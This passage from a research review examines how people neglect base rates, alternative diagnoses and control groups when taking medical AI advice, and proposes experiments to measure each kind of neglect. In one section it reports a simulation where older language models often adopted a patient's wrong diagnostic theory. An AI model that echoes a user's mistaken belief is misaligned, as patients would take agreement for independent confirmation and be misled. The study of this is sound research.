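There is also evidence that people consider alternatives without help. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, 2010) compared predictive judgements, which go from cause to effect (how likely is a depressed patient to be lethargic?), with diagnostic judgements, which go from effect to cause (how likely is a lethargic patient to be depressed?).

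The researchers asked each question twice, the second time adding that no other cause was present. Ruling out other causes should make the effect less likely in the predictive question, because fewer things could produce it. In the diagnostic question, it should make the named cause more likely. If the answers don't change, people were probably not considering other causes to begin with.

In the first experiment, 265 mental health practitioners answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The participants in the two later experiments were students, who answered on a scale from 0 to 100.

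| Experiment | Direction | Other causes possible | No other cause present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | Cause to effect | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| | Effect to cause | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Students, goals and actions | Cause to effect | 59 | 59 |
| | Effect to cause | 55 | 83 |
| Students, causal transmission | Cause to effect | 75 | 76 |
| | Effect to cause | 69 | 94 |

People considered other causes only when they reasoned from effect to cause, as in diagnosis. The students correctly gave lower diagnostic answers when the other causes were stronger. The evidence for the practitioners is weaker, because their answers moved in the right direction but not very far. If a patient is lethargic and nothing else could explain it, depression should be close to certain, but the practitioners gave an average of only 6.7 out of 10.

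These results don't really contradict the sticker experiments. People who know something about lethargy can think of several causes for it, whereas nobody can recall how often an invented disease produces a rash. Fernbach and colleagues also asked for a judgement, while Doherty and colleagues asked people to choose information. Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2016) gave people a diagnostic problem in which they could look up the different parts of Bayes' rule, and found that most did not spontaneously search for the figures on the alternative. A user may therefore be vaguely aware that other diseases exist but not find out how well they fit the symptoms.

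Fernbach and colleagues suggest that asking people for a diagnostic judgement could reduce the bias. This might matter for chatbots, which often explain a diagnosis from cause to effect. For example, a chatbot might say that an overactive thyroid speeds up the metabolism, which causes weight loss and a racing pulse. People tend to forget other causes when they reason in this direction. Asking "how likely is thyroid disease, given these symptoms?" might remind the user that anxiety can also cause them, though the experiments did not involve AI advice.

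### A ranked list of five diagnoses

One possible remedy is for the AI to name the alternatives itself. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which is now long out of date, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

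| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The last column counts only the first diagnosis on the list. The ranges show the difference between cases where the accompanying explanation was correct and cases where it was not.)

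The list did worst, although listing alternatives should help most against pseudodiagnosticity. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give doctors an illusion of completeness, so they stop looking for a sixth. This can explain only some of the errors. The first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, but in three of those the correct one was second on the list, so radiologists who accepted the first had already been shown the right answer.

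The ranking may have done more harm than the length of the list, because a user who sees a disease in first place may assume the comparison is finished. The list named other diseases, with a short justification for each, but did not show how much better one disease explained the scan than another. People in the sticker experiments failed to look up this same kind of information.

GPT-4 was also right more often in the step-by-step format. Its answer was correct in 16 cases, compared with 13 for the first diagnosis on the list. This gap of 15 percentage points in the AI's accuracy was larger than the 9.7-point gap between the two groups of radiologists, so much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better answers rather than more useful explanations.

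Spitzer and colleagues tried to adjust for this with a regression that accounted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still did best. However, by default they count a list as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in it. If the regression used that definition, it would not have removed the disadvantage of lists that ranked a wrong diagnosis first.

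When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage disappeared. On these cases, radiologists were right 96% of the time with the list, 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 90% with a single diagnosis and 78% without AI. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this leaves out the cases where the format could have made the most difference. The result still suggests that a list is harmless when its first diagnosis is right.

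The figures for wrong diagnoses are also less striking than they look. They come from seven cases in the list format, five in the single-diagnosis format and four in the step-by-step format, and the cases were not all the same. Some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others, and radiologists without AI might have made the same mistakes. A fairer comparison would present the same wrong diagnosis in each format and count how often radiologists make it without AI.

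### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, proposes a bigger change, which he calls "evaluative AI". He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always offers an opinion about the right decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most AI tools behave like Bluster, which makes people fixate on one hypothesis, and that they should behave more like Prudence.

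In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible categories down to three plausible ones without choosing between them. The doctor then selects one, say basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and location on the back support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can do the same for the other options before deciding.

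Miller's approach differs from telling doctors to keep an open mind. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept all the options open did not do much better. Miller concedes that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that his approach probably takes more mental effort. He recommends it for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider.

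Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 laypeople, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. The researchers measured the "weight of evidence" as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under a hypothesis with how probable it is under the alternatives. A symptom that 90% of patients have under either of two diseases gets a weight of zero, so the tool could not present it as support for one over the other.

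One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction, with no indication of which price the evidence supported. A third group saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no prediction. The AI's prediction was wrong for half of the 12 houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right | Average squared error |
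|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

The third group made significantly better judgements than the other two without taking longer, but the improvement was small. The two groups that saw no prediction agreed with wrong predictions about equally often, so hiding the prediction was enough to reduce over-reliance. Showing the evidence for every price mainly helped people reach the right answer when the AI was right. The labels may explain some of that benefit, since the second group had to guess what its evidence was about.

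Whether this trade is worth making depends on the AI's accuracy. Compared with the first group, the third group agreed about 21 percentage points less often with wrong predictions and about 7 points less often with right ones. If those figures stayed the same for a better AI, hiding its prediction would cost more correct answers than it saved once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. (This assumes that everyone who avoids a wrong prediction finds the right answer, so the true threshold is probably lower.)

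Weights of evidence also leave out the base rate. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of cheap, medium and expensive houses. In a clinic, the evidence might favour melanoma over a harmless mole by 10 to 1. If harmless moles were 100 times as common as melanomas among the patients, the lesion would still be 10 times as likely to be a mole as a melanoma. An interface that shows only the weights could therefore reduce neglect of alternatives but encourage base-rate neglect.

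Showing people the evidence for every option also doesn't protect them when that evidence is misleading. In a second experiment, where people explained their choices, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to a medium price. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three options chose medium, but the actual price was high.

### A less encouraging test

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reported a different result. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus. Some participants had no AI, and the others had one of four kinds of help.

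| Help from the AI | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.200 |
| Probability only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

Answering 50% every time would give an error of 0.25, so the evaluative AI group did only slightly better. But the differences between the groups were not significant, and the averages are noisy because each person made only four estimates. The study therefore failed to find a benefit, but it is not good evidence of harm.

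Participants in the evaluative AI group had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it. Only 63% of them opened the evidence in every round. The "evidence only" group saw the same evidence automatically and had a lower average error. This fits Miller's worry that people won't engage with the evidence.

Kornowicz's task was also a poor test of whether evaluative AI helps people consider alternatives. Participants judged only whether an income was above the median, so evidence against one answer was evidence for the other, and there was no third possibility to overlook. Le and colleagues' task was better in this respect because it had three options. In medicine, there can be dozens of possible diagnoses, so evaluative AI could help most there, but looking through all the evidence would also take the most work.

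The approach has some support from clinical practice, though not from a trial. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed the development of a tool that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video over 18 months. Clinicians trusted the tool once they could compare its predictions with their own assessments, and a simple graph of the predictions helped them compare. But because three clinicians tested the tool on nine infants, and saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, the study can't show whether such comparisons improve diagnoses.

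### When the patient's theory narrows the AI's

With evaluative AI, the user chooses which hypotheses to examine. Chatbot users often do this unintentionally by mentioning a theory in their question. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* used a simulation to test how much difference this makes.

The simulation used 1,273 questions from an American medical licensing exam. A language model played the patient and answered questions for three rounds, then the model under test chose one of four options. In half of the conditions, the patient believed a plausible wrong answer, emphasised the facts that fitted it and played down the rest. The patient's instructions still included all the facts. The last column of the table shows the results when the model was also told to consider "all relevant medical aspects".

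| Model | Neutral patient | Patient with a wrong theory | Same, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68% | 49% | 54% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64% | 25% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61% | 36% | 40% |

All six models are long out of date. The same study also tested o1-mini, an early model that reasons before it answers, and its accuracy fell only from 87% to 85%. A patient's theory may therefore reduce the accuracy of current chatbots much less than the table suggests, although the study did not test any of them.

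When the models were wrong, between 47% and 81% of their answers matched the patient's theory. The paper compares this with 33%, the share expected if errors fell evenly on the three wrong options. That baseline is probably too low, because the researchers chose the most plausible wrong option as the patient's theory, and the models would pick that option more often even without the patient's suggestion. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the theory influenced the models.

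When a chatbot agrees with a patient's theory, the patient may feel that a second opinion has confirmed it, but an answer that merely repeats the theory adds almost no evidence. In the simulation, ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo chose the patient's wrong theory in about 61% of all cases. As a rough estimate, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 even if it always agreed with patients who were right. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with a wrong theory in about 16% of cases, so its agreement could have a ratio of up to about 6.

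The damage seems to occur partly during the conversation. The researchers also had o1-mini make the final diagnosis from transcripts of the other models' consultations. It was right 78–85% of the time when the patient was neutral and 64–76% when the patient was biased. When o1-mini questioned the biased patient itself, it was right 85% of the time. The other models might have failed to ask about something that pointed to a different disease.

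The simulation is a severe test because the patient held on to one theory throughout, and that theory was always wrong. Real patients are sometimes right, for instance when they recognise a kidney stone because they have had one before. A model that ignored every patient's theory would do well in this simulation but might miss useful evidence in practice.

### Suggestions during a live consultation

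If alternative diagnoses can get lost while a doctor or a chatbot is still asking questions, an AI might help most by suggesting them at that stage. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation, continuously updates a list of possible diagnoses, and suggests questions and physical examinations. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all based on difficult cases. The researchers randomly chose whether the doctor had the assistant for each case, and the doctors could not consult any other source. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

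After each consultation, the doctors submitted up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, after statistical adjustment. For the first diagnosis alone, the figures were 47.8% and 57.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Cusacovich and colleagues did not measure how many hypotheses the doctors considered during a consultation. The submitted lists are the closest substitute, and they show little broadening. The share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was listed but not first rose only from about 14.5% to 17.6%. Most of the estimated improvement therefore came from better first diagnoses, although both figures are very uncertain. The assistant's suggested questions may also have helped by bringing out new facts, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the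 list.

Unlike the radiology experiment, the study has this comparison, because the assistant also generated suggestions in consultations where doctors couldn't see them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56% of consultations after adjustment, compared with 39% for doctors who didn't see it. Most of the apparent over-reliance would therefore have occurred without the AI, presumably because the same misleading symptoms suggested the same disease to both the doctor and the assistant. The remaining difference of 17 percentage points could be due to harm from the suggestions or to chance.

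The assistant appeared to help most with the hardest cases, where accuracy was 44 points higher with it, and to do slight harm in the easiest ones. This pattern is less informative than it looks because the researchers classified cases as hard when doctors without the assistant did badly on them, based on only about three consultations per case. Some cases would count as hard because those doctors were unlucky, and the doctors with the assistant would then do better on them even if it had no effect.

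## Experiments that would measure each kind of neglect

The Madrid experiment could estimate how many of the doctors' wrong diagnoses would have occurred without the assistant, but it could not show what the doctors had overlooked. A doctor who follows wrong advice gets the same score whether she forgot that the disease is rare, failed to think of another disease, or trusted the assistant too much.

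Research on AI advice mostly produces scores of this kind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured whether people relied on an AI at the right times, and most of these compared people's answers before and after the advice. They point out that agreement with an AI does not show how its advice influenced people. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers don't measure reliance and only check whether people do better with an AI than alone.

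### Four reasons to act on a false alarm

Suppose an AI flags a healthy patient for a disease that 1% of people have. Its flags have a likelihood ratio of 10, so a flagged patient has a 9% chance of being ill. Four doctors order a biopsy, even though a biopsy makes sense only above 20%.

| What the doctor did | Chance of disease the doctor has in mind |
|---|---|
| Ignored the base rate and started from even odds | 91% |
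| Gave the flag twice the weight it deserves | 50% |
| Thought that 5% of people have the disease | 34% |
| Judged the chance correctly, but orders a biopsy for anything above 5% | 9% |

All four doctors followed wrong advice and are equally accurate, but they need different help. A reminder that the disease is rare wouldn't help the doctor who overrated the flag, and the doctor with the low threshold may only need to hear more about the harm biopsies do.

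Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual scores can contradict each other. When people working with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have trusted it too little. But when researchers look at the individual answers in such experiments, they often find that most of the lost accuracy came from accepting the AI's mistakes, which looks like trusting it too much.

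Their solution is to measure the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely separately from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans. The AI is right about 45 of the 50 sharp scans and 15 of the 50 blurred ones. A doctor who follows it on the sharp scans and overrules it on the blurred ones gets 80 right. A doctor who always follows it gets 60 right, and loses 20 by following it too often. A doctor who follows it on half of the scans of each kind gets 50 right. She follows it as often as she should, so her whole loss of 30 comes from following it on the wrong scans.

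This is more informative than a single score, but it still doesn't show why she chose the wrong scans. If the AI were usually right about a common disease and usually wrong about a rare one, a doctor who neglected base rates would have the same kind of loss as a doctor who couldn't tell a sharp scan from a blurred one. To find out which information people neglect, experimenters have to change each piece of information separately and see whether people's answers change.

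### Changing the base rate and the source

An experiment on base rates could use invented patients who have each given a blood sample. Participants read how common the disease is among similar patients (1%, 5%, 20% or 50%) and estimate the probability that the patient has it. They then see a positive or negative verdict on the sample, with its error rates, and estimate the probability again. The verdict is positive for 90% of ill patients and for either 9% or 45% of healthy ones. Each participant sees all 16 combinations of base rate, verdict and false-positive rate.

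One group reads that the verdict on the sample came from an AI, another that it came from a laboratory test, and a third that it came from a human specialist. The error rates are identical. A fourth group sees no verdicts, to check that people can use these base rates when they have no other information.

The experiment needs two false-positive rates to distinguish people who start from even odds from people who commit the inverse fallacy. If the only rate were 9%, both groups would give almost the same answers.

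Grether's formula then gives each participant a weight for the base rate and a weight for the verdict. The table shows what people might answer under the AI label, assuming they give a laboratory test its proper weight and the base rate half its proper weight. The false-positive rate is 9%.

| Answers under the AI label | Positive, 1% ill | Positive, 50% ill | Negative, 1% ill | Negative, 50% ill |
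|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9% | 91% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Same as for the laboratory test | 50% | 91% | 1% | 10% |
| AI deepens base-rate neglect (weight 0.2) | 80% | 91% | 4% | 10% |
| People overrate the AI (weight 1.5) | 76% | 97% | 0.4% | 4% |

If people only carry their existing habits over to AI advice, their answers will be wrong by the same amount under every label. If the AI makes them neglect the base rate more, they will give the base rate less weight under the AI label than under the other two, but give the verdict the same weight under all three. Researchers can't distinguish this from overrating the AI by using a positive verdict about a rare disease, since 80% and 76% are too close, but they can by using the other three columns.

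Researchers have already used many parts of the proposed experiment. Branch and colleagues crossed two base rates with five false-positive rates, but asked for only one probability and attributed every verdict to a computer. Huang and colleagues compared an AI with an equally accurate test and asked for probabilities before and after, but their physicians had to supply the base rate themselves. Kovach and colleagues fitted Grether's formula to each participant separately. The proposed experiment adds a human source and states the base rates under different source labels.

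The human source is harder to arrange when the predictions are real. Kovach and colleagues note that experimenters would have to lie about who made a prediction or choose human advisers whose answers happen to match the AI's, and such advisers would not be typical humans. They also plotted data from a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues that misled people about the source. Laypeople in that experiment changed their answers similarly whether the advice was labeled as human or AI. With invented patients, experimenters can ask participants to imagine the source instead of deceiving them.

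Participants should never see the blood sample. If they could examine the same evidence as the AI, they might have their own beliefs about when the AI is wrong. Kovach and colleagues show that almost any change of estimate would then be compatible with Bayes' rule, except a move away from 0% or 100%. If participants can't see the sample, the AI's verdict is new information and there is one correct estimate.

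### What the first estimate does to the second

Asking people for a probability before the verdict could itself reduce base-rate neglect, because someone who has just typed "1%" is unlikely to forget it. This may be one reason the physicians in earlier experiments neglected their own priors so little. In the courtroom experiment by Agudo and colleagues, judging first also made people less vulnerable to the AI's errors.

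Half of the participants should therefore give only a final estimate. The experimenter can still calculate their weights, because the base rate and the error rates are known. If only this half neglects the base rate, asking for a first estimate is an easy remedy, and experiments that always ask for one have underestimated the neglect. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer in steps.

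Sixteen answers are enough for a rough estimate of one person's weights. Suppose a participant's answers scatter around the formula by one unit of log odds, so that she typically answers between 27% and 73% when the formula predicts 50%. Each of her weights then has a margin of error of about 0.3. That would distinguish someone who gives the base rate half its proper weight from someone who uses it fully, but not a weight of 0.8 from a weight of 1. Showing her every combination twice would reduce the margin to about 0.2.

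Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log odds, so Kovach and colleagues replaced them with 0.5% and 99.5%. If someone moves from 50% to 100% after a verdict with a likelihood ratio of 10, replacing 100% with 99.5% gives the verdict a weight of 2.3, while replacing it with 99.9% gives 3. Replacing 0% with 0.5% would also be a poor choice for rare diseases, where the correct answer can be 0.1%. Participants could instead say how many of 10,000 such patients are ill, which allows small answers.

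### Changing the recovery rate without treatment

To measure control-group neglect, the experimenter keeps the recovery rate with the drug at 70% and varies the rate without it. The last two columns of the table show the ratings we would expect from someone who ignores untreated patients and from someone who gives them half their proper weight.

| Untreated patients who recover | Correct rating (ΔP) | Causal power | Ignores the untreated | Half-neglects the untreated |
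|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 62.5 | 70 | 60 |
| 45% | 25 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 70 | 35 |

The key measurement is how far the ratings fall from the top row to the bottom one. A single rating is hard to interpret because 60 is too high by ΔP but slightly too low by causal power. By both measures, ratings should fall by at least 50 points, whereas a person who ignores the untreated patients will not lower their ratings at all. The middle row helps distinguish people who use the control group a little from those who notice it only when the drug is plainly useless.

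Vinas and colleagues used the recovery rates of 20% and 70% with separate samples of physicians, who chose whom to treat. The proposed experiment would randomly assign people to one of three recovery rates for untreated patients, and would also vary how they get their evidence. Some participants would see records of 20 treated and 20 untreated patients, in which 14 of the treated patients recover and 4, 9 or 14 of the untreated ones do. Others would decide for themselves which patients get the drug.

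If ratings fall properly when people see the fixed records but stay flat when they choose whom to treat, people can use control-group data but don't collect enough of it. If ratings stay flat in both groups, people ignore the data even when they have it. Too little data can mislead even a careful physician. If the drug is useless, a physician who leaves only three patients untreated still has a 22% chance of seeing at most one of them recover, which would be some reason to think the drug works.

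Choosing might also affect ratings independently of the data, for example because people like to think they chose well. To test this, a third group could watch the choosers' records without making any choices. If both groups give the same ratings, the data explain the ratings, but if the choosers rate the drug higher, the act of choosing also raises ratings.

To measure the AI's effect, the experimenter tells some participants that an AI recommends the drug for these patients, tells others that a medical guideline does, and gives the rest no recommendation. Suppose the ratings without a recommendation are 60, 48 and 35. If the AI raises them to 70, 58 and 45, people believe the AI but pay as much attention to untreated patients as before. If the ratings become 65, 60 and 55 with the AI but not with the guideline, the AI has made control-group neglect worse.

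Participants should also estimate the recovery rates with and without the drug, in case they understand "effective" differently. This question should come after the rating because it draws attention to untreated patients.

### How many people it takes

The number of participants depends on how much their ratings vary. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the standard deviation was between 24 and 25 points for patients whom the AI had labelled less sensitive. Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 8 points between two groups, such as people who saw an AI's recommendation and people who saw a guideline's. With a standard deviation of 25, the number needed in each group is

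$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 25^2}{8^2} \approx 153$$

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Ratings for the patients labelled highly sensitive varied less, with standard deviations of 15 and 17. With a standard deviation of 15, about 55 people per group would be enough.

A sample of 153 people per group is only enough to show that the AI raises ratings. To show that it increases control-group neglect, the experiment has to test whether ratings fall less between the 20% and 70% conditions with the AI than without it. This requires four groups, and the errors of all four averages add up. Detecting an 8-point difference between the two falls requires about 307 people per group, or more than 1,200 in all.

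Few researchers could recruit that many physicians. Even the nationwide survey by Huang and colleagues had only 372. Agarwal and colleagues had each radiologist work under several conditions because they judged that comparing separate groups would be too expensive, except for very large effects. If each person gives both ratings and the two have a correlation of 0.5, the simple 8-point comparison needs about 77 people in total instead of 306. Researchers could reasonably test laypeople in separate groups first, then repeat the most important comparisons within a smaller sample of physicians.

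### Recording which facts people ask for

Neglect of alternatives is easiest to see in the questions people ask before they have made up their minds. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports an experiment close to what is needed. Family physicians read a short description of a patient, gave a first diagnosis, and then could request up to seven further facts from a list. For one patient, they also saw 12 suggested diagnoses before making their requests.

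However, the physicians always worked without suggestions first, so practice or fatigue could also explain a difference between the two conditions. Requests for facts about the patient are ambiguous too, because a doctor who asks about fever may want to confirm her diagnosis or to test it against another. Her purpose would be much clearer if she asked what share of patients with a rival disease have fever.

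The sticker experiments offered percentages of this kind, but critics dispute what people's choices mean. According to *From is to ought, and back*, Crupi and colleagues argued that the researchers applied the wrong standard and that the usual choice is not necessarily an error.

A calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a patient has a rash and a fever, diseases A and B are equally common, and 65% of patients with A get the rash. The user can look up one more percentage and assumes that each unknown percentage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The user would be right 57% of the time by choosing A without looking anything up. Looking up how common the rash is in B raises this to 62%. Looking up how common the fever is in A instead, which is supposed to be worthless, raises it to 65%.

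The proposed experiment avoids this problem by giving the patient one known symptom and telling users what the missing figure could be. For example, users might be told that 60% of patients with A have the rash, and that the figure for B is either 20% or 95%, with equal probability. A user who accepts A without asking is right 51% of the time, and one who looks up the figure for B is right 66% of the time. If a correct diagnosis earns 100 points, the figure is worth 15 points, so users who want points should pay 5 for it. The other figures on sale, such as the share of patients with A who have joint pain, are worthless if nobody has examined the patient's joints.

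Some participants get the suggestion of A from an AI, some get it from a colleague, and some get no suggestion. Those who get one read that the adviser has seen only the rash and the 60% figure, and so has no more information than they do. The experiment needs this detail because if the AI had other information and were right 95% of the time, spending points on a further figure would usually be a waste, and not asking for it would be no mistake.

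| What the user does | Buys figures about A | Buys the figure about B |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the two diseases | No | Yes |
| Neglects alternatives | Yes | No |
| Accepts the suggestion without checking | No | No |

If the AI leads people to buy more figures about A and fewer about B than the colleague does, it makes neglect of alternatives worse. If people buy fewer figures about both, they are checking less, which is closer to automation bias. A count of how often people follow wrong advice would combine the two effects.

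Purchases are also a better measure than time spent. *Check the box!* reports an experiment on AI-based personnel selection in which some participants learned that the system could make errors. These participants spent about half as long as the control group on one level of the system's pages (121 seconds against 234), but they spent longer on the detailed pages at that level (74 seconds against 48) and clicked more. Whether they checked more carefully therefore depends on the measure used.

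Participants should also list the diseases they are considering, before and after the advice. The experimenter should then check whether they drop a disease that is known to fit the symptoms well. This is more useful than counting the diseases on each list, because a doctor who goes from five to two after good advice may be right to do so. Since making a list may prompt people to think of alternatives, half of the participants should make one only at the end.

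### Coding conversations with a chatbot

Participants could each receive a page of facts about a patient, play that patient in a conversation with a chatbot, and then decide what is wrong and what to do. Because participants can ask the chatbot anything, the experimenter needs rules for classifying their questions, such as the proposed coding scheme below.

| What the user asks | Example | Information sought |
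|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Do many people my age get this? | Base rate |
| What else could explain the symptoms | Could it be anything else? | Other hypotheses |
| How well another disease fits | Does anxiety make your hands shake too? | Evidence under a rival |
| What happens without treatment | Would it go away by itself? | Control group |
| What else supports the diagnosis | Which other signs of thyroid disease should I have? | Support for one hypothesis |
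| Whether to trust the answer | How sure are you? | The chatbot's reliability |

Experimenters would also have to code the chatbot's messages, because a user who never asks about anxiety hasn't neglected anything if the chatbot has just explained how often anxiety causes these symptoms. The chatbot's first reply should therefore be the same for everyone, except that it mentions the rival disease to a random half of participants. Participants can then talk freely with the chatbot, and experimenters can measure whether those whose first reply left out the rival disease ask about it and whether they still include it in their final list.

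A comparison group could send the same messages to a person who can copy the chatbot's first reply. Without this group, the experiment would show that chatbot users forget to ask about alternatives, but not whether the chatbot is the reason, since patients may also forget to ask their doctors.

Two people should code each conversation without knowing which version the participant saw. Their percentage agreement can be misleading because the questions the study is looking for are probably rare. Suppose each coder marks 10% of messages as questions about a rival disease, and they agree on 90% of all messages. They would agree on 82% if each marked 10% at random. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement, is only 0.44 here, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A language model could code thousands more conversations, but its coding would need to be compared with the human coders' in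 the same way.

After the conversation, researchers could ask participants to explain in their own words how they decided. Huang and colleagues asked physicians an open question like this before showing them any statements to agree with. If the statements came first, a participant who read "I considered how common the disease is" might claim to have done so even if they hadn't.

### Seeing the same case twice

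Measuring exactly how one person's answer changes with AI advice requires two judgements of the same case, one with the AI and one without. Because people may remember a case when they judge it again, Agarwal and colleagues used three designs to address this problem.

| What each radiologist reads | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 60 patients once each, 15 in each of four conditions, with the conditions in random order | Nothing to remember | No radiologist sees the same patient with and without the AI |
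| 60 patients four times, at least two weeks apart | Same patient under every condition, in varying order | Radiologists may remember; takes months |
| 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it | The AI can't influence the first reading | Answers may change just because it is the second reading |

The two-week break, or washout, seems to have worked, because radiologists moved their answers towards an AI prediction on the screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the order of conditions did not affect the quality of diagnoses, though radiologists got faster with practice. This evidence makes their fixed-order results more credible, and an experiment that uses only a fixed order would lack it.

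In the base-rate experiment, the experimenters can give invented patients different names and the same numbers, so nobody has to read a case twice. Repeated cases also draw attention to the base rate, which is harder to avoid. People notice the base rate more when it changes from case to case, and a doctor in one clinic rarely sees it change. The experimenters should therefore analyse everyone's first case separately. From one answer per person, they can't estimate how much weight each individual gives the base rate, but if they assign four base rates at random, they can test whether people in the AI group respond less to the base rate than people in the other groups.

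### Error rates, stakes and arithmetic

Many experiments use an AI that is wrong far more often than a real one, because experimenters need mistakes to measure over-reliance, and an AI that is wrong 5% of the time would make only two in 40 cases. The mammogram experiment is one example, and Sánchez warns against applying its figures directly to practice. The base-rate experiment doesn't need the AI to make mistakes, because every answer can be compared with a correct value, whether or not the patient turns out to be ill.

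If half of the verdicts are positive when only 1% of patients are ill, an attentive participant may suspect that the stated base rate is false, since an AI with these error rates should flag no more than about 10% or 45% of such patients. The researchers should tell participants at the start that they selected equal numbers of positive and negative verdicts. They should also not tell participants who was ill, because the outcomes might contradict the base rates.

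Participants may answer less carefully about invented patients because their mistakes harm no one. Huang and colleagues reply that this affects both of their groups equally, so the difference between an AI and a dipstick is still valid. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because physicians may take an imaginary AI less seriously than a test they use all the time, simply because it feels more hypothetical. Huang and colleagues also found that physicians who prescribed more antibiotics in the survey worked in clinics that prescribed more to comparable real patients, which is reassuring about the survey answers in general.

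Paying a random subset of participants for accuracy would show whether stakes change base-rate neglect. Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists a $120 bonus, which they were more likely to win if their errors were smaller. Kovach and colleagues used a similar rule and paid for either the first or the second estimate, chosen at random, so that participants had a reason to answer both carefully. They told participants only that honest answers gave the best chance of a bonus, because an earlier study had found that explaining the rule in detail made answers less truthful.

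Poor arithmetic can look like base-rate neglect. Someone may know that the disease is rare, have no idea how to combine 1% with 90% and 9%, and guess 50%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* avoided calculations by describing the base rates in words, but an experimenter can't work out the correct probability from "very rare". (It also measured participants' skill with numbers, for a possible later study.)

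A better test might be to give half of the participants a calculator that applies Bayes' rule once they have entered a base rate and the error rates. If their errors disappear, the problem was arithmetic. If they enter 50% for a disease that 1% of people have, the experimenter can see directly that they neglected the base rate. Poor arithmetic should affect answers about the AI and the laboratory test equally, so it is more likely to distort the overall amount of neglect than the difference between the two sources.

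The AI's output must also require the user to add the base rate. A calibrated probability already accounts for it, so a participant who sees one is right to disregard the stated base rate, and an experimenter who expects a weight of 1 on that rate will mistake a correct answer for neglect. The AI in the proposed experiment therefore gives only "positive" or "negative" verdicts.

Another group could see calibrated probabilities, with a note that these already include the base rate, so the correct weight on the stated base rate is 0. People who understand what the base rate is for should give it a weight near 1 when they see a verdict and near 0 when they see a probability. If a lesson about rare diseases teaches participants to use the same weight in both cases, it would improve their answers when they see verdicts but worsen them when they see probabilities.
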